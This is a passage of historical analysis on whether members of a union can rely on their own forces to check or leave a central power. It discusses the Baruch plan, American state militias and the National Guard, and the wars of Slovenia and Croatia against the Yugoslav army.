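The board expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and gave the Authority the job of redrawing it. It also asked how the Authority could take back an activity it had already licensed, but did not answer the question. By the time scientists found that a reactor was dangerous, a country might depend on it for electricity. Asking that country to hand over the reactor could give it a reason to leave, and having the reactor would make leaving easier.

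### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept most of the board's design, including the worldwide distribution of dangerous plants. His largest change was to how violations would be punished. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences, including seizing any plant the Authority owned or had licensed. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch proposed removing the veto in atomic matters, arguing that "the bomb does not wait upon debate".

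The atomic plants on a country's territory were to be its insurance if international control failed. The Acheson-Lilienthal report treated seizure of those plants mainly as a warning to which other states would respond. Baruch proposed making it an international crime with guaranteed punishment, but he did not say whose forces would punish a great power.

Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, thought the argument over the veto was pointless because, if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, agree that the veto was "strategically irrelevant". This is probably right about a war between great powers, which a vote could neither start nor prevent. But a veto could still stop the UN from declaring a member guilty and organising sanctions against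 it. The Soviet Union had reason to value that protection, because it was heavily outnumbered. In the final vote on the plan, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

Baruch also promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was in effective operation. The board's plan had allowed for the same thing. Acheson's committee pointed out in its letter accompanying the report that the United States could keep making bombs after the Authority began work and would have to stop only at some later stage.

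### Insurance during the transition

The Authority would take control first of raw materials, then of production plants, and finally of explosives research, when it would learn how to build a bomb. The board assured Americans that if the effort collapsed partway, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position", because bomb plants would still be on its soil. The United States would also keep its bombs until the schedule required it to give them up.

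The Soviet Union would have had to give up some of its own insurance early on, by letting foreign geologists survey its uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could take the information and then abandon the agreement with little to lose. They describe it as a feature of Baruch's plan, though the board had also put raw materials first. Wallace made the same criticism at the time. He compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

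The United States could also reverse its concessions more easily than the Soviet Union could. If the agreement failed, the United States could start making bombs again and would still know the locations of Soviet mines, which would be obvious targets in a war. The American promise to disarm later therefore faced a commitment problem, because by the time it came due the United States would know more about Soviet weaknesses and would still have its bombs.

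Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed Baruch's order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that the plan did not provide for inspection. National courts would punish violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would have lost its bombs, while the Soviet programme could have continued in secret. President Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

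The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. Cables from Stalin's papers, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted to answer American complaints that the Soviet proposals did not cover control. In November Stalin approved Molotov's suggestion of permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Soviet Union would have had a veto there, so it would have kept its protection against punishment.

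### Why the talks failed

The Commission adopted its report at the end of December 1946. Gromyko had again demanded an early ban on atomic weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of a single treaty on control, according to a news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. Two years later, Soviet instructions on a proposed system of production quotas still required a ban first.

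A better schedule might have narrowed the gap. For example, the United States could have destroyed a tenth of its bombs each time the Authority finished surveying a tenth of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would then have gotten something in return at every stage, although Oak Ridge and Hanford would still have been in the United States. The board had treated the schedule as a matter for diplomats that would affect whether nations accepted the plan but not whether it worked. In practice, whether nations accepted the plan and whether it worked were hard to separate, since the strategic balance would not exist until the transition was over.

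Probably no schedule would have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. Moscow would have seen inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington as a grave threat. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The recollection is late, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

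The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their atomic weapons programs while they negotiated. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American intelligence officers and military planners had expected.

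## Could state militias check the American federal government?

In 1787 a convention in Philadelphia proposed a constitution for the United States that would let a new federal government raise an army, and each of the thirteen states had to decide whether to ratify it. The states already had militias, forces of ordinary citizens who trained occasionally and served in emergencies. The Federalists, who supported the constitution, argued that these militias could defeat the federal army if it threatened liberty. Their opponents, the Anti-Federalists, pointed out that the constitution also gave the federal government power over the militias.

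### The Anti-Federalist case

Many Americans already thought that a permanent army endangered liberty. *Strict Subordination* (Fletcher, 2023) traces this fear to the English Civil War, when Parliament's New Model Army became a political force, and to the British occupation of Boston before the Revolution. In 1776 Virginia's leaders called a militia drawn from the people the "safe defense of a free state" and warned against standing armies in peacetime.

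A New York essayist writing as Brutus feared that a federal commander might seize power, as Caesar and Cromwell had. He wanted the Constitution to limit the peacetime army to guards for arsenals and frontier posts, and to require a two-thirds vote in Congress to raise any troops in peacetime. Another anonymous writer, the Federal Farmer, worried more about the militia. He feared that Congress might train only a fifth or an eighth of the men, choosing the young and those with little property, who would serve as an army while everyone else was defenceless.

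Patrick Henry, a former governor of Virginia, raised a simpler objection at his state's ratifying convention in June 1788. Congress would be responsible for arming the militia, so it could make the militia useless by neglecting to arm it. The states would still appoint the officers, but the officers would have no armed men to lead.

### Madison's arithmetic

James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 46*, answered such fears by comparing the size of a federal army with that of the state militias. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the federal government had the largest army the country could support and that this army was entirely loyal to it. He put the limit at one percent of the population, or 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers. By his estimate, nearly half a million militiamen would oppose them, or 17 to 20 for every regular soldier.

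Most of those militiamen would have had little training. Alexander Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 29*, called training the whole militia "as futile as it would be injurious", because the lost work would cost nearly as much as running all the states' civil governments. He thought most men could do little more than keep weapons and assemble once or twice a year. He wanted a smaller, well-trained corps, which was what the Federal Farmer feared. Hamilton thought such a corps would make a standing army less necessary and would be the best protection against one.

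The state militias also could not count on being armed. The Militia Act of 1792 required free white men aged 18 to 44 to supply their own muskets but set no penalty for those who did not.

Madison also assumed that the states would resist together. Suppose the army has 30,000 men, a share *t* of the 500,000 militiamen is trained and armed, and the states that resist hold a share *s* of the militia. If the other states stay out of the fight, the resisters outnumber the army when

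500,000 *st* > 30,000.

If every militiaman is ready, the resisting states need only 6 percent of the militia. If one in four is ready, they need 24 percent. But the other states could send their militias to help the federal government, and the condition then becomes

500,000 *st* > 30,000 + 500,000(1 − *s*)*t*.

The resisters now need 53 percent of the militia if every man is ready, and 62 percent if only one in four is. These are only head counts, and regular soldiers would probably beat an equal number of militiamen. Madison's margin was still large enough to make up for a lot of poor training, but it disappeared if the states took different sides.

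Hamilton (1787) argued in *The Federalist 28* that state legislatures could detect a usurper's plot early, communicate with one another and combine their forces, whereas citizens of a country with no regional governments would have to rise without a plan. He added that if the federal army defeated one state, it would have to leave to fight the others, and the defeated state could then rise again.

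In their essays, Hamilton and Madison defended the ability of many states to resist a tyranny together, but promised nothing to a state acting alone. That ability would be little help to one state that wanted to leave while the others were content. Hamilton expected the federal government to use force against an insurrection, and thought it might need regular troops if the insurrection spread through a whole state.

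### Who commanded the militia?

The Constitution divided control of military force between the federal government and the states. Congress could raise an army, but could fund it for no more than two years at a time. Congress could make rules for organising, arming and disciplining the militia, while the states appointed its officers and trained its men according to those rules. Congress could provide for calling out the militia to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections or repel invasions, and the President commanded any part of it in federal service. States could not keep their own troops in peacetime without Congress's consent.

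A governor therefore commanded the militia only until the President called it out. If a governor planned to use 10,000 men to resist federal troops, a presidential order might put those men under federal command. If they obeyed, the federal government's chance of coercing the state (*p*) would rise and its losses from doing so (*C*) would fall.

Hamilton answered that the states would have "a preponderating influence over the militia" because they would appoint its officers. This protection depended on whom the officers would obey if the governor and the President gave them conflicting orders. Governors could appoint loyal friends, but an officer who obeyed the governor might face a federal court martial.

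The federal government soon used militias against citizens of another state. In 1794 President Washington led nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states against a tax revolt in western Pennsylvania. Hamilton had ridiculed warnings that Virginia's militia would march hundreds of miles to subdue Massachusetts, but he had also said that a neighbouring state's militia might properly help put down sedition.

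### Threats and refusals before the Civil War

State militias may have helped protect the election of 1800. Two Republicans, Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr, had tied for first place, so the House of Representatives, which the rival Federalist Party dominated, had to choose between them. Republicans feared that the House would instead keep the Federalist president, John Adams, in office. The constitutional lawyer Akhil Amar recounts in *Some New World Lessons for the Old World* (1991) that leading Republican governors threatened to call out their militias if Congress stole the election. The national army was small, and the House chose Jefferson. Amar considers this perhaps the finest hour of the "military check", but he also credits the honour of leading Federalists, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

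During the War of 1812 against Britain, the governors of Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island refused to supply the militia units that the federal government requested. The highest judges in Massachusetts advised that a governor could decide whether an emergency justified calling out the militia. Madison, now president, did not use force against the governors. The federal government later refused for years to repay Massachusetts for its militia's wartime costs.

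The governors could hinder the war without fighting anyone, because the federal government had too few soldiers of its own. The countries that withdrew their contingents from the UN force in the Congo had similar influence. A global authority that recruited its own army would not depend on its members for soldiers.

In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court rejected the legal theory behind the refusals. The case concerned a New York militiaman who had disobeyed a call-up during the war. The Court held that the President alone decided whether an emergency existed, and that this decision was conclusive.

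South Carolina went further in November 1832 by declaring two federal tariffs void within its borders and threatening to secede if the federal government used force. It raised about 25,000 volunteers, roughly four times the size of the regular army. President Andrew Jackson prepared to bring in troops from other states. No other state joined South Carolina, and some of its own citizens armed themselves to support the Union.

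In March 1833 Congress passed one law allowing Jackson to use force to collect the tariffs and another that gradually reduced them. South Carolina then withdrew its declaration. The risk of bloodshed may have made Congress readier to compromise, but other Southern states also disliked the tariffs, so South Carolina might have won some reduction without its volunteers. Its failure to attract allies suggests that it would have lost a war.

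### Secession and slavery

Eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861, after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency on a promise to stop slavery from spreading into the western territories. The regular army had only about 16,000 soldiers, far fewer than in Madison's imagined case, and many of them were on the western frontier. Southern state forces seized federal forts and arsenals. In April 1861 Lincoln called on the states for 75,000 militiamen. Four slave states still in the Union refused, and seceded rather than fight the seven that had already left.

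The seceding states had about a fifth of the country's free population, well short of the majority they would have needed if the rest of the country fought them. Madison had also underestimated how large an army could be. By 1865 the Union had about a million soldiers, more than 4 percent of the population of the states that supplied them. The Confederacy lost after four years of war, which killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

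Lincoln had reasons to fight beyond the value of the Southern states themselves. He argued in his first inaugural address that the North and South could not move apart and would still have to deal with each other after separating. Amar points out that the two countries might have fought over the West, and that the South would have controlled the mouth of the Mississippi, on which much of the interior depended for trade. He adds that enslaved people would have escaped north, both sides might have fortified the border, and European powers might have intervened. As in Butt's account of secession, fear of what the departing states would do raised *V*, the value of holding them. The South's armed forces would have made those dangers worse.

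Amar regards the South's use of its militias as an abuse of the military check. Lincoln had won a lawful election, Congress and the courts were open to Southern complaints, and the new government had done nothing unconstitutional. The secessionists were chiefly defending slavery, though they claimed to be defending their liberty. Members of a global authority could also use their forces to protect a bad cause, and the authority could not design those forces to work only for good ones.

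Southern militias had protected slavery from the beginning. They supplied men for the patrols that caught enslaved people travelling without permission, and Virginia's militia helped crush Nat Turner's slave revolt in 1831. Henry had warned at the ratifying convention that a slave revolt would not count as an invasion, so Virginia might need Congress's help to suppress it.

Madison's half a million "citizens with arms in their hands" did not include enslaved people, who made up nearly a fifth of the population at the first census in 1790. Hamilton claimed in *The Federalist 28* that if either level of government violated the people's rights, the people could use the other against it. Enslaved people could not vote for either, and for many of them the state government was the more direct oppressor. A state strong enough to resist the federal government was a danger to them, and it took a federal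 army to end slavery in the South.

### Does the Civil War count against the design?

Daniel Deudney takes the early United States as a model for world order. In a 1995 article, he called the Union between 1787 and 1861 the "Philadelphian system", in contrast to Europe's system of fully sovereign states. The people were sovereign, and they divided authority between the states and the federal government. The federal government had no monopoly of force, because much of the country's military strength lay with armed citizens in state militias.

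The Philadelphian system lasted more than seventy years and survived the crises of 1801, 1812 and 1833 without a war between the states and the federal government. Slavery caused the war that ended it, and a country with all its forces under central command might have fought over slavery too. Countries with large national armies have often had civil wars. The system's end therefore does not prove that divided force makes war inevitable.

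The design did affect the kind of war that was fought, because it gave secessionists state governments to organise them, officers to train recruits and a legal command structure from the first day. Without these, they might have given up sooner, never begun, or fought a guerrilla war, which could have been shorter or longer. Although the federal government started with a very small army, state forces failed to deter it from fighting because it could raise a large army from the states that stayed.

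The Constitution also had no clause on secession. Southern leaders claimed that a state could leave on its own, whereas Amar argues that only a national majority could lawfully dissolve the Union. With no agreed procedure, each side could call its own troops the lawful ones. A formal exit right would have removed the dispute over whether a state could lawfully leave, but the disputes over the West, the Mississippi and fugitive slaves would have remained.

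Amar still sees some value in a military check. He suggests that large state militias are probably unnecessary and even dangerous, but that small forces able to expand quickly could deter a central government from abusing its army. He compares them to firms that might enter a market if a monopolist raised its prices too far. The comparison is weaker for exit, because a monopolist usually cannot stop a new firm from hiring workers, while a central government that sees a small force starting to expand can attack it early.

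### From militia to National Guard

After the Civil War, Congress gradually brought the organised militias into the national military. The Militia Act of 1903 gave federal money and weapons to state units, by then known as the National Guard, in return for regular drills and federal inspections. This addressed Henry's fear that Congress would leave the militia unarmed, but it also made the states dependent on federal equipment. Since 1933, everyone who enlists in a state's Guard has also enlisted in a reserve force of the US military, so a federal order can move them from state to federal service.

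In 1957, Governor Orval Faubus ordered the Arkansas National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower put the whole Arkansas Guard under federal command and sent in army paratroopers. Guardsmen who had blocked the students then had to protect them. Faubus lost control of his troops without a battle, and that allowed the students to exercise their right to attend.

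Governors kept some power to refuse federal calls for training until the 1980s, when several objected to sending their Guard units to Central America. In 1986 Congress barred governors from refusing overseas training because of its location, purpose, type or schedule. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, argued that this violated the states' constitutional authority to train the militia. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), reasoning that Guard members ordered into federal service were part of the national army and no longer part of the state militia.

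The Court noted that a state could also keep a separate defence force at its own expense, and that Congress had exempted members of such forces from being drafted into the armed forces. The Court thought the President might still be able to call them out as militia. Some states have these forces, but they are small and mostly help with disasters.

Federal troops now outnumber state troops, the reverse of the balance when Madison wrote. The US military has about 1.3 million people on active duty and the National Guard has about 430,000, or roughly three regulars for every Guard member. The federal side also has nearly all the heavy bombers, warships and nuclear weapons. In 1991, Amar thought it would be "fanciful" to treat state militias as a counterweight to the national army. He credited much of the military's restraint to its long habit of obeying elected civilians.

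### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Donald Trump took command of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. Governor Gavin Newsom sued. A federal statute allows the President to take command of the Guard if there is an invasion or rebellion, or the danger of either, or if he is unable to execute federal law "with the regular forces". A district judge ruled against Trump within days, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court let him keep control while the case continued.

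Trump also sent Guard units across state lines. According to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*, his administration sent some of the California troops to Oregon after a judge blocked the use of Oregon's own Guard. In October 2025 it sent members of the Texas Guard to Chicago, which the governor of Illinois opposed and the governor of Texas supported. Here the governors were divided, largely by party, whereas Madison had expected every state government to "espouse the common cause" against federal overreach.

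The Supreme Court ruled against the administration at a preliminary stage in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the military, so this provision would apply only if the President had legal authority to enforce the law with regular troops but was unable to do so with them. The administration had not identified any such authority. The Court did not decide whether judges may review the President's findings. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito cited *Martin v. Mott* as strong evidence that judges must accept those findings.

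The Guard deployment in Los Angeles ended after that decision. On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the deployment had probably been illegal from the start. As Somin (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, the court held that judges can review such orders and owe the President only limited deference. It also rejected the claim that there was a rebellion. The California Governor's Office (2026) presented the ruling as a defence against authoritarian power.

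The governors won these cases in court, and none of them ordered the Guard to resist. Their success depended on judges who were independent of the President and on an administration that obeyed the rulings. Winning also took time. Trump kept control of some California troops for about six months, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling came sixteen months after his first order. A state trying to leave a union could lose its government in far less time.

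The rulings also left the President with other options. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result in the Illinois case, but on narrower grounds. He noted that the Court had not addressed the Insurrection Act, a separate law on using troops at home, or rejected the President's claimed power to protect federal property with regular soldiers. He warned that the decision might lead presidents to use the regular military more and the National Guard less. Trump had already sent about 700 Marines to Los Angeles in June 2025, and no governor had any say over them.

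## Did their own armed forces let Slovenia and Croatia leave Yugoslavia?

Yugoslavia, a communist federation of six republics, created its republics' forces to fight foreign invaders, whereas the American states had militias before they had a federal government. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, whose army did not resist. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, had broken with Moscow twenty years earlier and feared that his country would be next. The regular force, the Yugoslav People's Army, could not have held off a Soviet invasion for long, so the government added the *Territorial Defence*, a force of part-time soldiers organised by republic and municipality.

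In a war, the federal army would first fight a short conventional battle with tanks and aircraft. The Territorial Defence would then carry on a guerrilla war in small units, even if the enemy captured its headquarters. This plan needed light weapons in nearly every town, people trained to use them and local commanders who could act without orders from Belgrade, the capital.

In wartime, the federal presidency, which had one member from each republic and from each of Serbia's two provinces, would have commanded both the federal army and the Territorial Defence. In peacetime, the republics and municipalities ran and paid for their own Territorial Defence, though career officers from the federal army held most senior posts. Marijan's *Aggression of the Yugoslav People's Army on the Republic of Croatia 1990–1992* describes a 1988 reorganisation that placed the republics' Territorial Defence staffs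 under the army's regional commanders in wartime.

Units that knew how to block mountain roads against Soviet tanks could also block them against Yugoslav tanks. Three months before the fighting began, the CIA assessment *Yugoslavia* (1991) warned that the forces for a civil war were already in place, as an "unintended consequence" of the country's defence doctrine.

### The disarmament of May 1990

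Slovenia and Croatia held their first multi-party elections in the spring of 1990. In both republics the communists lost to parties that wanted a much looser Yugoslavia or none at all. On 14 May General Blagoje Adžić, the chief of the general staff, secretly ordered the army to move the Territorial Defence's weapons into its own depots. Slovenia's Territorial Defence staff, still loyal to the army, passed the order down on 15 May. Šteiner (2026), in *The Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection and the Beginnings of Resistance*, notes that this was the day before Slovenia's new government took office.

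Drnovšek, who represented Slovenia on the federal presidency, recalls in *Confiscation of Territorial Defence Weapons* how Adžić explained the order to the presidency. Adžić called it a "regular, routine activity" that would protect the weapons from theft, and said the army might return them once the republics could store them safely. Borisav Jović, Serbia's member and the presidency's new head, wrote more frankly in his diary on 17 May, "Practically speaking, we have disarmed them."

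Some Slovenian municipalities refused to hand over any weapons. In the town of Slovenske Konjice, 27 officers and their friends signed a letter demanding that the weapons stay. The new defence minister, Janez Janša, banned further transfers on 17 May and the republic's presidency did so a day later, according to RTV Slovenija, but by then most of the weapons had gone.

Estimates of how many weapons Slovenia kept vary. According to Marijan, in *Armija i Slovenija 1984.–1991. godine*, the army reckoned it had left 14.5 percent, or 12,753 pieces. *Clandestine Blue Network*, a study of the Slovenian police's part in these events, gives about 16 percent, or some 15,000 infantry weapons. According to the CIA, Slovenian officials said they had kept half. They had a reason to exaggerate, because the army was more likely to leave them alone if it thought they were well armed. At the two lower estimates,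 Slovenia could have armed about a fifth to a quarter of the 60,000 members of its Territorial Defence.

Croatia lost nearly all its weapons. The CIA described its force of 200,000 as "effectively disarmed". The force's former commander, Zdravko Novoselić, later told a parliamentary inquiry that his associates had hidden some weapons, including in a Zagreb factory, according to Hina's *Withdrawal of Cro Weaponry in 1990 Was Coup Against It*. Timing may partly explain the difference between the republics. The army had taken Croatia's weapons by about 22 May, but the new parliament did not meet until 30 May, so Croatia had no government ready to forbid the transfer.

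Drnovšek opposed the seizure but considered it "in effect a lawful move". Slovenia kept its weapons because local officers disobeyed an order, though they had little legal support for doing so.

### Slovenia's hidden command

In July 1990 Janša and the interior minister, Igor Bavčar, began to turn this scattered resistance into a secret organisation, the Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection. National Protection was an old institution of local guards for factories and neighbourhoods. The republic could legally control it, so its name gave the new organisation some legal cover.

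By the end of September the organisation had a headquarters for the republic, 13 for its regions and 62 for its municipalities. According to *Clandestine Blue Network*, the organisers planned to mobilise about 21,000 Territorial Defence soldiers and more than 11,000 police officers and reservists. They also hid weapons near each unit. Svete (2012), in *Manevrska struktura Narodne zaščite med strateškim konceptom in taktično realizacijo*, adds that the structure never mobilised and that many of the people assigned to it did not know they were in it. The police were especially useful because the republic already commanded them lawfully and the federal army had not taken their weapons.

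Slovenia's parliament then amended the republic's constitution, on 27 or 28 September (accounts differ), to put the Territorial Defence under Slovenian command in peacetime and keep Slovenian conscripts closer to home. The secret organisation soon handed its command to the Territorial Defence's new Slovenian chief. On 2 October the federal presidency assigned the Territorial Defence to the army's regional headquarters in Zagreb, but Marijan notes that nobody could have carried out that order without a fight. Slovenia's local commanders obeyed the republic, unlike Arkansas's guardsmen, who had obeyed President Eisenhower in 1957.

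### The ten-day war

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991. That night the federal government, under Prime Minister Ante Marković, decided to take control of Slovenia's border crossings. Customs duties paid for much of the federal budget, including the army. On 27 June the army sent 1,990 soldiers with 122 armoured vehicles towards the borders, along with 361 federal police and 270 customs officers.

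Slovenian units blocked the roads, surrounded the federal army's columns and cut off electricity, water and food to its barracks. They also shot down helicopters on the first day. The Slovenia Times' *Slovenia's Ten-Day War* counts 22,300 federal army personnel in Slovenia at the start, against 16,000 Territorial Defence members and 10,000 police. By 4 July Slovenia held all the border crossings. *Serbia (Yugoslavia)*, from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, records 47 federal and six Slovenian soldiers killed in battle. Several Slovenian police officers and civilians also died, as did about a dozen foreigners, some of them lorry drivers caught in the fighting.

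On 7 July the two sides and the European Community agreed that Slovenia would suspend further steps towards independence for three months. On 18 July the federal presidency voted to withdraw the army from Slovenia. The last soldiers left in October. By Marijan's account, the army left behind about 70 percent of the weapons and equipment it had there, including more than 200 tanks and other armoured vehicles.

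Drnovšek thinks the weapons that Slovenia kept in 1990 were extremely important to this result. They gave the republic something to organise around, but the rifles saved in May 1990 would have done little against helicopters and tanks. Much of its strength came later. The CIA believed that by March 1991 Slovenia had re-equipped its force with automatic weapons and light anti-aircraft and anti-tank arms, many of them from abroad.

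The war was also a poor test of whether Slovenia could have survived a serious invasion. The Yugoslav army sent fewer than 2,000 soldiers to occupy border posts and expected little resistance. When the operation failed, its commanders planned a full-scale offensive, but Serbia's leaders rejected the plan on 1 July.

The army might have struggled to carry out that offensive anyway. Its conscripts came from every republic, and the CIA had predicted that their discipline would break down if they had to fight Slovenes or Croats for long. The federal defence secretary, General Veljko Kadijević, later complained that Serbs had refused to go to Slovenia.

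### Croatia's longer war

Croatia had to build its forces almost from nothing. It expanded its police into a force of at least 40,000 and bought several thousand assault rifles from Hungary. According to Marijan, the federal army then used these purchases to justify moving against the Croatian government. The purchases also frightened many of Croatia's Serbs, about 12 percent of its population, who remembered the mass killing of Serbs by a Croatian fascist state in the Second World War.

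In August 1990 armed Serbs blocked the roads around the town of Knin. Croatia sent police in helicopters to stop them, but federal jets turned the helicopters back. Over the next year the federal army placed troops between the two sides in what it called buffer zones, which in practice protected the territory the rebels had taken. By the summer of 1991 the army was openly fighting alongside the rebels in several areas.

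In September Croatian forces surrounded the army's barracks across the republic and cut off their supplies. The garrison at Varaždin, one of the largest, surrendered on 22 September. General Martin Špegelj, Croatia's former defence minister, estimated that Croatia captured 250 tanks, 400 to 500 heavy guns and about 180,000 firearms in this way. That was nearly one for every member of the Territorial Defence force that the army had disarmed the year before. The planners of 1946 had expected countries to seize atomic plants on their own soil if international control collapsed, and Croatia seized the army's depots in much the same way.

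Three days after Varaždin fell, the UN Security Council banned arms sales to the whole of Yugoslavia. The embargo hurt the departing republics far more than the federal army, which had large stocks and its own weapons factories. Croatia could still buy arms from smugglers, at higher prices and with less choice. The captured barracks gave it heavy weapons that would have been very hard to smuggle.

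Kadijević had planned to blockade Croatia, cut it into pieces and force it to surrender. Too few reservists reported for duty, and the army spent nearly three months taking the town of Vukovar, which fell in November. A truce in January 1992 stopped most of the fighting, and the European Community recognised both Croatia and Slovenia that month. Croatia had left Yugoslavia, but Serb forces held more than a quarter of its territory, and Croatia did not recover most of that land until 1995. The war killed about 20,000 people.

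### Weapons, minorities and Serbia's aims

Slovenia kept more of its weapons than Croatia and had a much shorter war, which seems to support keeping weapons. But the two republics differed in other ways. Serbs made up only about 2 percent of Slovenia's population, and Slovenia had no border with Serbia. Serbia's leaders, who had growing influence over the Yugoslav army, had little interest in holding Slovenia.

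Jović's diary shows that this attitude came well before the war. In March 1990 he told Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, that "Yugoslavia can do without Slovenia", and Milošević agreed. When Jović showed him an army plan against Slovenia and Croatia in February 1991, Milošević wanted to act only against Croatia. On 5 July, with the war in Slovenia almost over, the two men told Kadijević to concentrate the army around the areas of Croatia and Bosnia where Serbs lived. They were willing to let the rest of Croatia leave too, though it was badly armed.

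In the simple model of coercion used so far, a single centre places one value, *V*, on keeping a member. Yugoslavia's centre was divided. The army's commanders wanted to hold the whole country together, so they placed a high *V* on both republics. Serbia's leaders placed a low *V* on Slovenia and a high one on the Serb areas of Croatia. Slovenia's forces mattered because they defeated the commanders' first attempt to keep Slovenia in Yugoslavia, which gave Serbia's leaders an opportunity to stop a second. If the army's columns had reached the border unopposed, the army would have held the crossings and the customs revenue, and Slovenia would have had to bargain to get them back. It might still have left, but probably later and on worse terms.

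Macedonia left Yugoslavia without a war, even though it had less force than Croatia. It had also lost its Territorial Defence weapons in 1990, and only about 2 percent of its people were Serbs. Its voters chose independence in September 1991, and the army left by agreement the following March, taking nearly all its equipment with it. The comparison with Croatia is imperfect, because by then Yugoslavia was already breaking up and the army was exhausted from fighting in Croatia.

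Bosnia's voters also chose independence in early 1992, in a referendum that most Bosnian Serbs boycotted. The army had cut Bosnia's Territorial Defence from about 293,000 members in 1987 to 86,000 by the end of 1991. The cuts were uneven. In 1988, for example, the mainly Muslim Sarajevo district lost 42 percent of its force, while the mainly Serb Banja Luka district lost 16 percent. When the federal army formally withdrew in May 1992, it left tens of thousands of soldiers and most of their heavy weapons to a new Bosnian Serb army. The arms embargo still applied, and the Bosnian government had few barracks to capture and controlled no coast. About 100,000 people died before the war ended in 1995.

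In these four republics, the size of the Serb minority predicts war better than the share of weapons kept. Slovenia and Macedonia had few Serbs and left with little or no fighting, while Croatia and Bosnia had many and suffered long wars. No republic had both a large Serb minority and a well-armed force of its own, so these cases don't show whether more weapons would have protected Croatia or Bosnia. More weapons might have deterred an attack, or they might have led the army to attack in 1990, when it was already drawing up plans to intervene.

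Even so, weapons affected how the wars went. Croatia could not stop the army from attacking, but the force it built and the arms it captured helped it survive as a state. Bosnia's military weakness left much of its population unprotected against better-armed forces.

### People inside the republics

A republic's forces protected only the people its government was willing to protect. Slovenian officials removed about 25,000 people from the register of permanent residents in February 1992. Most came from other Yugoslav republics and had not applied for Slovenian citizenship in time. They lost the right to live and work in the country, and some lost pensions or health care. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Slovenia had violated their rights.

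In Croatia, Serb forces and the federal army drove Croats and other non-Serbs from the areas they captured. After Vukovar fell, Serb forces took about 200 people from the town's hospital and killed them at a nearby farm. Croatian forces also killed Serb civilians, including dozens in Gospić in October 1991. When Croatia retook most of the rebel territory in 1995, at least 150,000 Serbs fled.

The Territorial Defence contributed to this violence because each municipality had its own units. The army let Serb municipalities in Croatia keep or regain weapons, and Kadijević later wrote that the army had fought alongside the Serb units. Serb rebels were using these local forces to leave Croatia while Croatia was using its own forces to leave Yugoslavia. Any plan that lets members of a global authority keep arms would face a similar problem, because regions inside a member could claim the same right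 to arms as protection against their own government.

### Leaving without an army

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Soviet Union with almost no armed forces of their own. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Moscow cut off its oil and most of its gas the next month, and by the end of June Lithuania's parliament had agreed to suspend the declaration during talks. Lithuania could not run its economy without Soviet fuel, so the Soviet government was able to press it without using the army.

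In January 1991 Soviet troops stormed the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, and 14 civilians died. Thousands of unarmed people then surrounded the parliament, which had only a few lightly armed volunteers inside. The troops could have taken the building, but Moscow did not order them to. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, needed Western loans and faced a rival, Boris Yeltsin, the head of the Russian republic, who openly supported the Baltic governments. A massacre would have badly damaged Gorbachev politically. In the model, the crowds raised *C*, the centre's losses from coercion, even though they could not have defeated its army.

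This protection depended on who ruled in Moscow. In August 1991, hardliners who might have accepted far more deaths tried to overthrow Gorbachev. Their coup failed within three days, and the Soviet government recognised Baltic independence in September. Russian troops stayed in Lithuania until 1993 and in Latvia and Estonia until 1994. The Baltic states show that a member can leave without an army, but may have to wait until the central government collapses.

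Within months of elections in June 1992, the Czech leader, Václav Klaus, and the Slovak leader, Vladimír Mečiar, agreed to dissolve Czechoslovakia. Klaus wanted rapid market reforms that Mečiar opposed, and the federal budget had long favoured Slovakia, so many Czech politicians saw little reason to keep Slovakia in the federation. Few Czechs lived there, and nobody seriously disputed the border. The two governments divided the federal army's property roughly two to one, in line with their populations, and the country split peacefully on 1 January 1993. Polls suggested that most citizens wanted to keep a common state, but neither government held a referendum.

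A member therefore does not need armed forces to leave if the centre has little reason to keep it, and may not need them if the centre is unwilling to kill civilians. A global authority that feared what a departing member might build would have more reason to use force than the Czech government had, and could tell its own soldiers and the other members that force would save lives.

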